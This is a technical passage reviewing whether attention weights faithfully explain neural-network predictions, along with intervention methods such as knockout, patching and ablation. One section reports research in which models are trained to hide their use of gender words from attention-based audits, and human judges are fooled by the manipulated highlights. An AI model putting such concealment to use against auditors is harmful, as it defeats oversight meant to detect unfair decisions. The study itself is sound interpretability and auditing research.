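Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the search had far too much freedom. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, so the search could adjust about 179 weights to reproduce a single number, and it started again for every review. The trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. Nobody had shown that any one model would produce the adversarial weights across a whole dataset. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

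### Removing items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only the weaker claim that attention weights rank the hidden vectors by importance, leaving aside how those vectors relate to the words. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to one and reran the final classification step. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training.

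Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes. Some used one attention layer over all the words. Others first combined the words in each sentence, then used a final attention layer over the sentences, usually ten or fewer.

In the models with attention over sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight nearly always changed the predicted probabilities more than removing a random one. Most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But the effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. Neither removal changed the decision in 84–90% of documents, depending on the dataset. In only 8–12%, removing the top-weighted sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not. Redundancy probably explains some of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

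Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In 16 models with encoders, they compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, ranking by gradient (how much the decision depends on each weight) and ranking by the product of gradient and weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but in ten of the models the gradient order needed fewer than the attention order for over half the documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

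A small example shows how attention weights can be worse than gradients at identifying the sentence whose removal changes a decision. Three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Per unit of weight, they change the predicted class's lead over its rival by −1, 4 and 1, so the lead is −0.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.9. Removing the sentence with the largest weight and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises the lead to 2.8, because that sentence supported the rival. Removing the second sentence in the same way turns the lead into −0.43, which changes the decision. The gradients rank the second sentence first because they have a sign, which attention weights lack.

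The test therefore penalises attention for ranking highly anything that strongly influences the losing class. Serrano and Smith acknowledge this limit and note that importance could also be defined as influence on any class. Attention might have done better under that definition.

The results also depended on the encoder. With recurrent encoders and attention over hundreds of words, changing the decision often required removing a large fraction of the items. It required removing far fewer when the encoder mixed each word only with its two nearest neighbours on either side. In models with no encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. Recurrence spreads the evidence over many positions, so no short list of hidden vectors could account for the decision, whichever method had ranked them.

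Bastings and Filippova report a more radical objection from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation at all, because that would require changing attention while every other variable stays the same, which is impossible in a deep network. But the shuffling and removal experiments changed the weights while holding the hidden vectors fixed. Only quantities computed after the attention layer changed, and a causal test is supposed to measure those effects. The real weakness of these experiments is that the model might never produce the altered weights.

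### Whether the model needs its attention weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers from the original study. They first replaced the learned weights with uniform ones and retrained the models. On the two news tasks, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, and is 1 at best) fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens some of the original evidence, because shuffling the weights can hardly matter in a model that performs almost as well with equal ones.

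Next they trained the same model from eight different random starting points to see how much the weights vary from that change alone. On sentences from film reviews, the weights were fairly stable. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied a great deal, so very different adversarial weights are less surprising there.

For the third test, they gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately and cannot see its neighbours. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this model too. The table compares the simpler model's F1 scores with those of the original LSTM. The last row uses weights from an adversary, described below.

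| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Whole reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
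| Simple model, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the LSTM's weights contain some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. But the LSTM computes its weights from the whole text, so they might also convey its prediction, for instance by emphasising favourable words in reviews it classifies as favourable. The simple model would then benefit from the LSTM's prediction as well as from information about which words matter.

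In their fourth test, they trained a complete model, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Unlike the earlier search, the adversary had to use one set of parameters for the whole dataset. Its success varied between tasks. On whole film reviews, it reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.693, with an F1 score of 0.905. On diabetes, it kept the original score at a divergence of 0.409, but at 0.646 its score fell to 0.690, below that of uniform weights. Models trained only to imitate the predictions diverged by 0.04 to 0.10.

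Diabetes is also the task where uniform weights reduced performance most. The weights were hardest to change where the model depended on them most, which suggests running the uniform-weights test before drawing conclusions from an attention map.

The adversary's weights mostly failed to help the simple model, and on review sentences they did far worse than uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that such weights are not an equally good explanation. But the test measures whether weights pick out informative words, and the adversary may have moved information from those words to other positions. Its weights could then accurately show which of its own hidden vectors it used, yet be useless to a model that processes each word separately. The test is therefore better evidence that ordinary weights are useful than that adversarial weights are unfaithful.

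### Models trained to hide what they use

An auditor who suspects a hiring model of using gender might check how much attention weight it gives to words such as "she" and "Mr". In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that a developer could defeat this check. They trained models to put almost no attention weight on chosen words while still using them to make predictions.

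One task was to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues increased this imbalance to encourage the models to use gender. Another task was to identify gender, which the pronouns revealed. For a third, the researchers added an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review sentence, and the chosen words were all the words in the review sentence. The table gives accuracy, with the share of attention on the chosen words in brackets.

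| Task and model | Chosen words deleted or masked | Ordinary training | Trained to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.001%) |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |

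Accuracy remained well above what the models achieved without the chosen words, so the models must still have been using those words. The BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on the sentiment task, but BERT did not. For BERT, the figures give the average across heads of attention from the [CLS] marker, which the model uses to make its prediction. Pruthi and colleagues also blocked the other words from attending to the chosen ones, so the information could not have moved to a neighbouring word.

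Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with the ordinary weights and for none with the manipulated weights, although both models relied on gender. They trusted the manipulated highlights almost as much as the ordinary ones, rating them 2.67 out of 4 on average against 3.00. Adversarial weights of the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained scored only 1.00, because they tended to concentrate on a single uninformative word. Three people is a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly.

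The models had more than one way of using words that received almost no attention. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on pronouns to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time, because its encoder had already copied the information to other positions. A model without an encoder dropped to about 50%. It had compensated for the tiny weights by making the pronoun vectors much longer. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector could reveal that the second model used the pronouns, but it would not reveal this for the BiLSTM, whose pronoun vectors did not need to be longer.

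Hiding attention reduced performance more in translation than in classification. An English-to-German model put 20.6% of its attention on the source words that corresponded to the word it was producing, and scored 24.4 on BLEU. Cutting that share to 7.0% lowered the score to 23.7, and cutting it to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6. Uniform weights gave 18.5, so this model depended more on attention than most of the classifiers did.

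These experiments show that attention maps can conceal what information a model uses, so the maps cannot prove that a model is fair when its developer has a motive to deceive. The experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because ordinary training does not reward concealing that information.

### Must an explanation be unique?

Jain and Wallace argue that if two very different attention maps go with the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, which need not be the only one ("existence does not entail exclusivity"). For example, if a review contains both "terrible" and "boring", and either word alone would be enough for a negative prediction, a map that highlights either one would be reasonable. Jain and Wallace anticipate this case and would want the model to highlight both words, though they accept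 that others may be satisfied with a sufficient explanation.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Either word can serve as a plausible justification of the verdict. But the map that highlights "terrible" would mislead someone who wants to predict what the model would do without that word, because the verdict would stay the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it is reasonable to demand a unique explanation when the aim is a faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs. They also concede that their own adversarial models should make researchers cautious about looking for one true explanation in attention weights.

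However, redundant words cannot justify every alternative map. In the film review, "was" is not a good reason for a negative verdict. An alternative map that highlights it shows that the hidden vectors are interchangeable, so even the original highlight on "waste" is a poor guide to where the evidence came from.

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) shows that the argument for non-exclusive explanations is still in use, adopting it for a model that attends to the sentences of a legal case. It also checks how the predictions change when the most attended sentences are removed. This check supports attention as an explanation only if removing other sentences of similar length changes the predictions less.

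### Different weights with the same output

In transformers, the uniqueness problem has an exact form. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that in a long enough text, infinitely many rows of weights give the same head output. Take a head with four tokens whose projected value vectors are the corners of a square:

| Token | Projected value vector | First row | Second row |
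|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both rows produce (0.5, 0.5). The vectors of A and D have the same sum as those of B and C, so the head can move equal amounts of weight from one pair to the other without changing its output. Everything the model computes afterwards is also the same, even though the dark and light squares are swapped between the two maps.

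In general, adding a number $\delta_j$ to each weight leaves the output and the total of the row unchanged if

$$\sum_j \delta_j\,\tilde v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $d_v$ the number of coordinates in a value vector before the output matrix. The projected value vectors span at most $d_v$ dimensions, so the condition on the left imposes at most $d_v$ constraints on the $n$ weights. The condition on the right adds one more. At least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change remain, so alternative weights exist whenever $n$ is at least $d_v + 2$. The new weights must also be positive, and a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them so because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

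In the example, $n = 4$ and $d_v = 2$, which leaves one direction, (−1, 1, 1, −1). BERT's value vectors have 64 coordinates, so a row of 1,000 tokens in a head of that size would leave at least 935 directions. In a model that predicts the next word, the early rows of a map are usually unique because they contain few tokens, but later rows are not.

The proof does not show that the alternative rows look very different from the original. If nearly all the weight is on one token, the other weights are already close to zero and can barely decrease. The head could then move a large amount of weight off that token without changing the head's output only if some mixture of the other tokens' value vectors came close to that token's value vector. A sharp peak on a token with an unusual value vector is therefore much better determined than a diffuse row.

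The proof also treats the weights as if they could vary freely. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the key vectors matters as well. A head computes its scores from one query with $d_k$ coordinates, so with the keys fixed it can reach only a $d_k$-dimensional family of weight rows, however long the text is. Keeping the output the same imposes up to $d_v$ conditions on that family. In BERT both numbers are 64, so changing the query alone should typically give no continuous range of alternative weights with the same output. This count is rough, and special arrangements of keys and values can break it. The argument resembles the objection to adversarial weights in recurrent models, that a set of weights may fit the output without being one the model would compute.

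Brunner and colleagues propose a correction called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the attention weights that the value vectors cancel out. Both rows in the example have the same effective weights: 0 for A, 0.17 each for B and C, and 0.33 for D. These weights still produce (0.5, 0.5), although they add up to only 0.67. They are the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give this output. They describe what the output requires, which may differ from the weights the head used. In the second row, B had four times the weight of D, whereas effective attention gives D twice the weight of B.

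In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. The large average weight on [SEP] in the middle layers disappears in effective attention, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that [SEP] has short value vectors there. Effective weights can be negative and may not add up to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) treats this as a defect and proposes "efficient attention", which is also unique for a given output but whose weights form a probability distribution.

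Claims about which weights a head used still hold, because nobody has to infer the weights from the output. But the further claim, that the model made its prediction because the head used exactly those weights, fails.

### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova question why researchers use attention to explain predictions. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal is to find the input words that matter most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed to find these words. They follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in it.

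Their review covers three families of methods. Occlusion methods remove a word and measure how the output changes. Propagation methods pass relevance backwards from the output, layer by layer. Gradient methods start from the gradient of the output with respect to a word's input vector. Multiplying this gradient by the input vector estimates how much the word contributed to the output.

Integrated gradients refines the gradient approach to handle outputs that have levelled off. It averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the distance between them. In the earlier example, the output stops rising at 1 and the evidence has a strength of 2, so the plain gradient is 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2 gives 1, which is the word's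 contribution to the output.

Bastings and Filippova argue that convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention, since common software can compute a gradient with one line of code and one extra pass through the model. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients directly. They cite work by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention even in translation, where attention first became popular for this purpose.

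Saliency methods also have faults, as the review acknowledges. Some give unreliable results, and removing a word can change a prediction only because the altered text is unlike the model's training data. A list of scores for individual words also cannot show that two words matter only in combination. The argument therefore shows that attention is the wrong first choice for ranking input words, but not that any saliency method ranks them correctly.

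It also doesn't rule out other uses of attention. Bastings and Filippova say that studying what attention heads do is a justified research goal. They add that attention may be useful to a different user, and cite an experiment in which highlights from attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. A saliency score for "Mary" would not show which head moved the name to the end of the sentence, but an attention map can at least suggest which heads to examine.

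### What carries over to large language models

The 2019 experiments do not transfer unchanged to language models. Serrano and Smith warn that checking whether the model's decision changes is too coarse a test for language models, because with so many possible next words, almost anything might change the top choice. Their study also left out multi-head attention. Bastings and Filippova note that models differ in how much they need attention, since random weights barely affect text classification but uniform weights substantially harm translation. Language models resemble translation models in this respect, because attention is their only way to move information between positions.

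Attention sinks would distort the shuffling test. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on a first token whose value vector is close to zero. Shuffling the weights will usually move the 0.95 to an ordinary token and make the head's output vector many times longer. The prediction may then change a lot. By the reasoning used in 2019, that would be evidence that attention explains the prediction, even though the token with the large weight contributed almost nothing to the head's output. This is the opposite of the risk in recurrent classifiers, where shuffling might have too little effect.

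The finding about encoders applies more directly to transformers. Attention ranked hidden vectors well when each contained one word, but badly when recurrence had spread the evidence across several vectors. Transformers also mix information between positions, which may be why last-layer attention did about as well as random scores when Huang and Chan removed the words it ranked highest. The uniqueness problem also gets worse with the long texts that transformers process, at least for attention rows without a sharp peak.

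A recent case shows how little an averaged attention map may reveal about success and failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why a language model sometimes gives an answer its instructions forbid. The attention averages give little sign that the model overlooks the instruction when it fails. Among the cases where most failures occur, average attention on the forbidden answer within the instruction, measured at the point of decision, was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The average on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both.

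The averages are similar, so a broad shift of attention did not cause the failures, but a change in a few heads could have, because averaging would hide it.

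## Checking an attention claim by intervening on the model

Testing whether the information a head moved affected the prediction requires running the model again with part of its computation changed. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly from the broadest to the most specific.

| Intervention | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | Everything the head adds, at every position | Does the model need this head? |
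| Block an edge | One position can no longer attend to another | Does the model need this link? |
| Zero a value | A token supplies nothing, but the weights stay the same | Does the vector this token supplies matter? |
| Patch | An internal quantity takes its value from a matched sentence | Does the difference between the sentences pass through here? |
| Freeze the weights | The values change while the weights stay as they were | Does the effect come from what the head moves or from where it attends? |

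### Removing a head

A head can attend very selectively and still have little effect on the output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines the heads of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. In the first layer, two heads had similarly concentrated attention, with an entropy of 0.22 on a scale where 1 means equal weights. Removing one had a large effect, but removing the other had almost none.

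"Removing" a head can mean several operations, which can give different results. Researchers can replace the head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on a randomly chosen text (resample ablation). *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the term "mean ablation" for another operation, which gives the head equal weights on all available tokens and leaves the values unchanged. The head then still adds the average of its projected value vectors. If two tokens have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), equal weights produce (10, 0), while zero ablation produces (0, 0). A model that depends on the constant 10, but not on how the head weights the two tokens, would get worse under zero ablation and hardly change under equal weights.

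Removing a head is too broad a test for a claim about one dark square, because it also removes everything else the head does. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, also links the parts of split words and years, so damage from removing it would not show which of these functions mattered.

### Blocking an edge

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called attention knockout, which sets the score between two positions to minus infinity before softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the attention weight between those positions becomes zero and the remaining weights in the row sum to one.

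They applied this to facts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They tested a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, each on about 1,200 facts that it got right. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other earlier words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used the same method on prompts in English and other languages and found the main drops in layers 10–20 for both.

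Geva and colleagues blocked every head in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 and five of GPT-J, so their results support a claim about a route between positions, but not about any single head. To test a single weight in one head's attention map, an analyst would block the link between those two positions in that head alone.

Blocking a link can miss information that reached the last position another way. It may have arrived in an earlier layer, which is why Geva and colleagues blocked several layers together, or through a third token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) blocked attention from most of the relation words to the subject. The correct answer then ranked lower in what later heads took from the relation words, so these words had been carrying some information about the subject.

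A drop in performance may also come from disturbing those layers in any way. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models read lists of named options, controls for this by blocking several kinds of link in the same layers, such as those from an option's marker to its name, to its description and to the question. A drop is informative if it is much larger than the drops from blocking these comparison links.

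### Zeroing a value

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) proposed value zeroing. They set one token's value vectors to zero in all the heads of a layer but keep the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights in that layer stay the same. They then measure the cosine distance between another position's output vectors before and after the change. They take these outputs after the feed-forward layer, which most of the attention-based measures they compare with value zeroing leave out.

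The test used BERT and sentences with a hidden word whose form depends on one other word, as "do" depends on "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". It measured how much the probability of the correct form fell when each word was blanked out in turn, and compared these drops with several measures combined across layers by rollout. The rank correlation with the drops was 0.26 for value zeroing, 0.19 for value-weighted attention and −0.10 for raw attention weights. After BERT was trained further on the task, the correlations were 0.31, 0.14 and −0.07.

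A correlation of 0.31 is still low. Value zeroing measures how much a position's vector changes within a layer, but that change may have no effect on later layers. Measuring the effect on the prediction requires keeping the value at zero and running the model to the end.

### Why the two interventions differ

Zeroing values can give very different results from the knockout used by Geva and colleagues, although they remark that the two have effectively the same blocking effect. An example is the three-token row with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, where the projected value vectors are again (−0.1, 0) for A, (2, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C.

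| Intervention | Weights on A, B and C | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (0.22, 0.05) |
| Zero A's value | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | (0.30, 0.05) |
| Block attention to A | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | (1.50, 0.25) |

Zeroing A's value removes only what A supplied, which was (−0.08, 0). Blocking A also gives its share of the weight to B and C, which now supply five times as much as before. In general, for a token $j$ with weight $\alpha_j$,

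$$o^{\text{zero}} = o - \alpha_j \tilde v_j, \qquad o^{\text{block}} = \frac{o - \alpha_j \tilde v_j}{1 - \alpha_j}$$

The two outputs point in the same direction, but the blocked one is longer by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_j)$. This factor is 1.05 for a token with a weight of 0.05, so the choice hardly matters, but it rises to 5 for a weight of 0.80. The formulas also hold for gpt-oss, where the extra term in the denominator receives part of the removed weight.

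Subtracting the original output from the blocked one shows what blocking responds to:

$$o^{\text{block}} - o = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - \tilde v_j)$$

Blocking a token has no effect if its vector equals the head's output, because the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors is then the same. For example, two tokens with vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of (10, 0.8). Blocking the first token changes the output to (10, −1), which keeps the shared first component of 10. Zeroing its value gives (1, −0.1), which reduces that component to 1. Blocking therefore better tests whether it matters which token the head attends to, while zeroing better tests whether the model uses what the token supplies.

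The redistributed weight may explain an odd result from Geva and colleagues. For 68.2% of the facts they tested in GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer pointed most strongly to the model's answer. That figure fell to 39.4% when the last position could not attend to itself, but to 44.4% when it could attend only to itself and the last token of the subject. Blocking more tokens had a smaller effect, possibly because their weight went to the two positions that mattered most.

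### Patching from a matched sentence

In patching, the replacement usually comes from a sentence that differs from the original in one respect, so the patch preserves most of what the two sentences share.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, patched single neurons in the feed-forward layers of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The task was to classify statements as true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Swapping the values of one or two neurons between the partners removed 53–57% of the gap between the model's scores for "true" and "false". The same procedure works for an attention head's output, its queries or the values at one position.

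Patching can also partly repair a damaged run. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) disturbed the direction of vectors in a model with 410 million parameters, then restored the attention outputs from an undisturbed run. This undid 28.4% of the damage to the model's predictions. When the disturbance changed the vectors' lengths instead, the same repair undid only 15.2%. The paper calls the repair imperfect because the restored outputs also enter the feed-forward layers, which may account for some of the recovery.

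Patching and removal can give different results for where a head matters. One of the TabPFN heads had its largest removal effect in the first layer but its largest patching effect at layer 6. Removal also takes away what the head contributes to both inputs, while patching shows only the effect of what differs between them.

The effect of a patch also depends on the state of the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measure combines a component's own effect and its interactions with other components. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary, this made some components look irrelevant and others look too important.

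For example, suppose two components $a$ and $b$ both equal 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the matched one. If the output is $a \times b$, patching the 0 for $a$ into the original run lowers the output from 1 to 0. Patching the 1 for $a$ into the matched run does nothing, because $b$ is still 0. If the output is instead the larger of $a$ and $b$, the first patch does nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Comparing patches in both directions reveals that the two components interact, which can't be seen from a single patch.

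### Freezing the attention weights

If patching a head's output changes the prediction, the cause may be a change in where the head attended or in what it moved. Using the attention weights from one run with the values from another separates these two causes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* made a similar separation when it traced the effect of three heads to the values at one position.

The separation fails when weights and values change together. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John", whichever name comes first. Let the value be 1 at "Mary" and 0 at "John", so the head adds 0.8 towards "Mary". If the names swap places, the weights and values move with them and the head still adds 0.8. Freezing the old weights puts 0.8 of the weight on the position that now holds "John", so the head adds only 0.2. Using the new weights with the old values also gives 0.2. Either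 change alone appears to do serious damage, although making both together has no effect.

Freezing weights can also prevent other heads from reacting to an intervention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sally". They changed the keys at "Sally" in the most relevant heads until the model gave generic aunts' names instead, which took roughly 3–10% of the heads. Changing fewer than half as many heads was enough when they froze the attention weights of all the others. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop.

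### Values the model never produces

Setting a number to zero does not always remove the information it carries. Ahmad and colleagues show this by placing every replacement on a common scale. Let $a$ be a neuron's value on a statement, $m$ the midpoint between this value and the one on the partner statement, and $v$ the replacement. Their measure, which they call the dose, is equivalent to

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

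A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint of its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the other statement. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement is a dose of −2, which pushes it past its value on the false statement instead of leaving it neutral between the two. If the values are 2.1 and 1.9, zeroing is a dose of −20.

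Replacing the value with an average works better overall, because the average tends to be near the midpoint of a pair's two values. It can still be far off when those values are close together. Under resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplies the replacement. The experimenter doesn't choose the dose in any of these cases, and it differs from one pair of statements to the next.

A large drop after zero ablation may show how the model reacts to a value it never produces on ordinary text. Patching in a value from a matched sentence avoids this problem for the value itself. Its combination with the rest of the run can still be one the model never produces, because the two come from different sentences.

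### When other heads make up for a removed one

Removing a head can badly underestimate its importance if backup heads compensate, as they do in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name mover heads. The margin between the logits (scores before the final softmax) of the correct and the repeated name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

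To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and kept the backups' outputs at their original values. The margin fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, so other parts of the model may have adjusted as well.

Compensation also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and might have encouraged backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect head by head in several models. On average, the models partly offset the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied between prompts and sometimes exceeded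 the head's original effect. Part of the compensation comes from the rescaling step, since removing one vector from the residual stream changes how much the model scales the others. Rescaling seems to play a minor role in the name-completion circuit, where Gong and colleagues found that the backups kept about 80% of their extra importance when they held the scaling fixed.

Backup heads are hard to find in advance because removing them from the intact model changes little. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they removed other sets of three heads that did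 similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the growth depends on which heads are missing, not only on how much damage their removal does.

Researchers disagree about what compensation is. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some components always push against a signal from earlier in the model, and this push weakens in proportion when the signal does. They tested this by changing the signal in steps and measuring how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

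$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $c$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the component works against the signal, so its contribution to the right answer grows as the signal disappears. Of 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

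The figures from Gong and colleagues are compatible with this account, since the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before any removal and contributed more as more name movers were removed. But Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, and they chose most components for outputs that clearly concerned truth or falsity. Other components may behave more like switches. If the response is proportional, weakening a head slightly instead of removing it will not avoid the problem, because the model offsets part of a small change too. Holding later heads at their original outputs avoids it under either account.

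### Mistaking a sink's removal for lost meaning

Blocking attention to a sink at the first word can seriously damage the model's output even if the sink contributes nothing, because its large share of the weight goes to the other tokens. An analyst may then wrongly conclude that the first word carried important information.

This problem could affect knockout experiments that never mention sinks. In "Beats Music is owned by", the first token belongs to the subject, so blocking attention to the subject may also block a sink, and part of the 60% drop could come from the redistributed weight. The redistribution is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Blocking only the subject's last token lowered the share of facts for which attention produced the answer from 68.2% to 37.7%, compared with 30.2% when the whole subject was blocked. When a subject has several tokens, its last token is not the first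 token of the prompt. Geva and colleagues also report the same sequence, relation first and subject second, for prompts that order them differently.

A direct check is to zero the sink's value vector in the same heads and layers. If zeroing it does little harm but blocking does a lot, the redistributed weight caused the damage. Another option is to block the link and then multiply the remaining weights in the row by $1 - \alpha_j$, which produces the same output as zeroing the value vector.

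### Why the head attended there

All of these tests concern what follows from a head's attention. Explaining why it attended to one token and not another requires taking apart the attention score. Kamath and colleagues describe the method that Luger and colleagues later applied to the link between "Ivory" and "a", which splits the score by features. If $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $f_{ia}$ is its strength at position $i$, the vector at that position is roughly $\sum_a f_{ia}u_a$. The score then becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature from the query side and one from the key side:

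$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b f_{ia}\, f_{jb}\; u_a W_Q W_K^{\top} u_b^{\top}$$

The full version makes the sum exact by adding terms for constants and for whatever the features don't capture. An analyst can sort the pairs by size to find the ones that contributed most.

In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 whether the colour of a banana is yellow, with a yes or no answer. The model answers "Yes", and if the question says "red" it answers "No". They found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected. Instead, they found two groups of heads that could attend from the colour word to "banana". In the first group, pairing yellow on the query side with banana on the key side raised the attention score, and pairing red with banana lowered it. In the second group,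 these effects were reversed. The first group adds information that the statement is plausible, and the second adds information that something does not fit.

They tested this by changing the input to the queries of these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums. They distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23" by whether the second number matched the difference between 18 and 23.

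Explanations that hold attention fixed could not have found this. Anthropic's earlier method traced influence through the model with the attention weights treated as constants, which made the calculation linear. Under that method, the influence of a feature at "banana" on a feature at the colour word is

$$\text{strength of the two features} \times \text{effect of } W_V W_O \times \alpha_{ij}$$

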